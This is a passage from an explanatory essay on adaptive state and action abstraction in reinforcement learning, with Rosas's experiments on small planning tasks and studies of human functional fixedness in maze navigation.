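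For example, suppose the forager merges full and stripped bushes with equal weights and starts by valuing "bush" at 0. The two kinds of bush differ in value by 1.4, and the merged state represents the wrong kind half the time, so the abstraction error is 0.7. The first update raises the estimated value from 0 to 0.8, which is more than the abstraction error. The next would raise it by only 0.42, which is less, so the forager should split the state now. If it kept updating the merged model, its estimate would climb towards 5 and it would nibble forever.

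Rosas tested the rule on small problems in which the program was given all the rewards and transition probabilities. The program could merge actions as well as states, and a state could belong partly to several groups. One setting, the weight on distortion in the rate-distortion trade-off, determined how much detail the summary kept. The program started with a coarse summary and moved to a finer one when the rule required it.

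The table compares exact merging of states and actions with the first adaptive summary that led to an optimal policy. The adaptive figures are effective shares, calculated from the number of bits the summary keeps.

| Task | State–action pairs | Share left by exact merging | Share left by adaptive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

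Ordinary bisimulation, which merges only states, saved nothing in any of the three. The adaptive summaries were smaller than the exact ones because some values could be slightly wrong without changing the best action. Most of the saving in Four Rooms came from merging states, while most of the saving in Taxi came from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few situations. The coarsest summaries of Taxi left out too much to be useful, and good performance required a relatively detailed one.

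Another test used a ring of two to seven computers, each more likely to fail if its neighbours had failed. The program could reboot one computer at a time. As the ring grew, the program needed a smaller share of the full detail to get 99% of the best return. Its summaries mainly kept how many computers were down and how the failures were grouped.

Even the largest ring has only 128 states, and the program calculated the distances between state–action pairs exactly. For Taxi, this meant calculating about 4.5 million distances, which is more work than solving the problem directly. The experiments therefore show that the rule can find a good level of detail, but not that it saves effort overall. Rosas presents them as a proof of principle and suggests that later versions could estimate both errors from experience.

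The program also used a weaker measure than the theorem requires, averaging the abstraction error over all state–action pairs instead of taking the largest error of any state. With 501 equally weighted states, as in Taxi, the average error could be 0.01 even if one state had an error of about 5.

### People who keep an old simplification

Rosas compares the rule to the way infants learn to walk. They seem to start with a coarse version of the problem, such as staying upright and reaching a parent, and refine it when practice stops helping. Adults don't always refine their view of a problem as readily. In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the lit candle to a wall. Many didn't think of emptying the box, tacking it to the wall and standing the candle in it. Psychologists call this tendency to see the box only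 as a container *functional fixedness*.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, suggest that people avoid both the mental effort of representing details, as in value-guided construal, and the effort of switching from one representation to another. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho gives the example of walking around a building. Treating the building as one solid obstacle is simpler than thinking about its rooms and corridors, and is nearly always good enough. But somebody used to thinking this way may not consider walking through a building even when that would be quicker.

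The researchers tested this in two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, using mazes made of notched blocks. In the early mazes the notches were of little use, so people could treat each block as solid. In later mazes, some notches provided shortcuts. As predicted, people ignored the notches in the early mazes and tended to keep ignoring them when they became useful.

In the talk *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho gives some results for the 377 people, who solved 12 training mazes and then 8 test mazes. The type of training had an effect of −1.90 on test performance, with a standard error of 0.17, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ho doesn't name the outcome in the slides. If it was whether someone used a notch, and the analysis was a logistic regression, the odds of using one were about seven times lower after one type of training than after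 the other. On the same reading, people used the notches more as the test went on (an effect of 0.11 per maze, with a standard error of 0.02), so their rigidity was partly temporary.

The researchers also built a model that chooses, for each maze, whether to represent only the blocks or the notches too. It accounted best for people's choices when it penalized both complexity and switching. The complexity penalty also helped predict how long people took to respond.

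Staying with a simplification can be reasonable if switching takes effort. Suppose representing the notches would save two steps per maze, after allowing for the extra complexity, and switching takes as much effort as ten steps. Switching is then worthwhile only for someone who expects more than five further mazes. Some people may instead have kept going round the blocks because they hadn't noticed that the notches had become useful.

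### Distinctions that leave no trace

A mover who leaves the couch out of a plan discovers the mistake by tripping over it. Somebody who ignores the notches gets no such warning, because a route around the blocks still reaches the goal and every step has the expected result. Their record of moves and outcomes doesn't show that a shorter route exists.

The same limit applies to every method that relies on an agent's own experience. Suppose the forager always starts at a full bush and always harvests, so it gets 1.5 each time. Its records would be the same if the bush never ran out of berries, even though nibbling forever would then be worth 10, because the two kinds of bush differ only in what happens after a nibble and this forager never nibbles. A test for dependence on history and McCallum's test would both find nothing. An estimate of abstraction error based on the agent's own experience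 would also miss this difference because, as Rosas shows, a small average error guarantees nothing about states that have no weight in the average.

The forager could find out whether the bush runs out by taking a single nibble, if it could then see whether the bush was still full. At an ordinary bush, this experiment would lower its return from 1.5 to 1.09, a loss of 0.41. At a bush that never ran out, it would raise the return by 8.5. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the forager thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the bush never runs out. The test signals that Åström recommended for adaptive controllers serve the same purpose and also disturb the system a little. When an experiment is too dangerous to try, the agent needs a detailed model from somebody else, who must have thought to include the distinction.

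A model built for one goal can also lack details that another goal needs. If a forager only collects berries, no test based on reward will lead it to record leaf colour, so its notes won't help a dyer who asks where the red bushes are. If the forager had stored its raw observations, as McCallum's later method does, it could sort them by colour afterwards, provided it could see colour.
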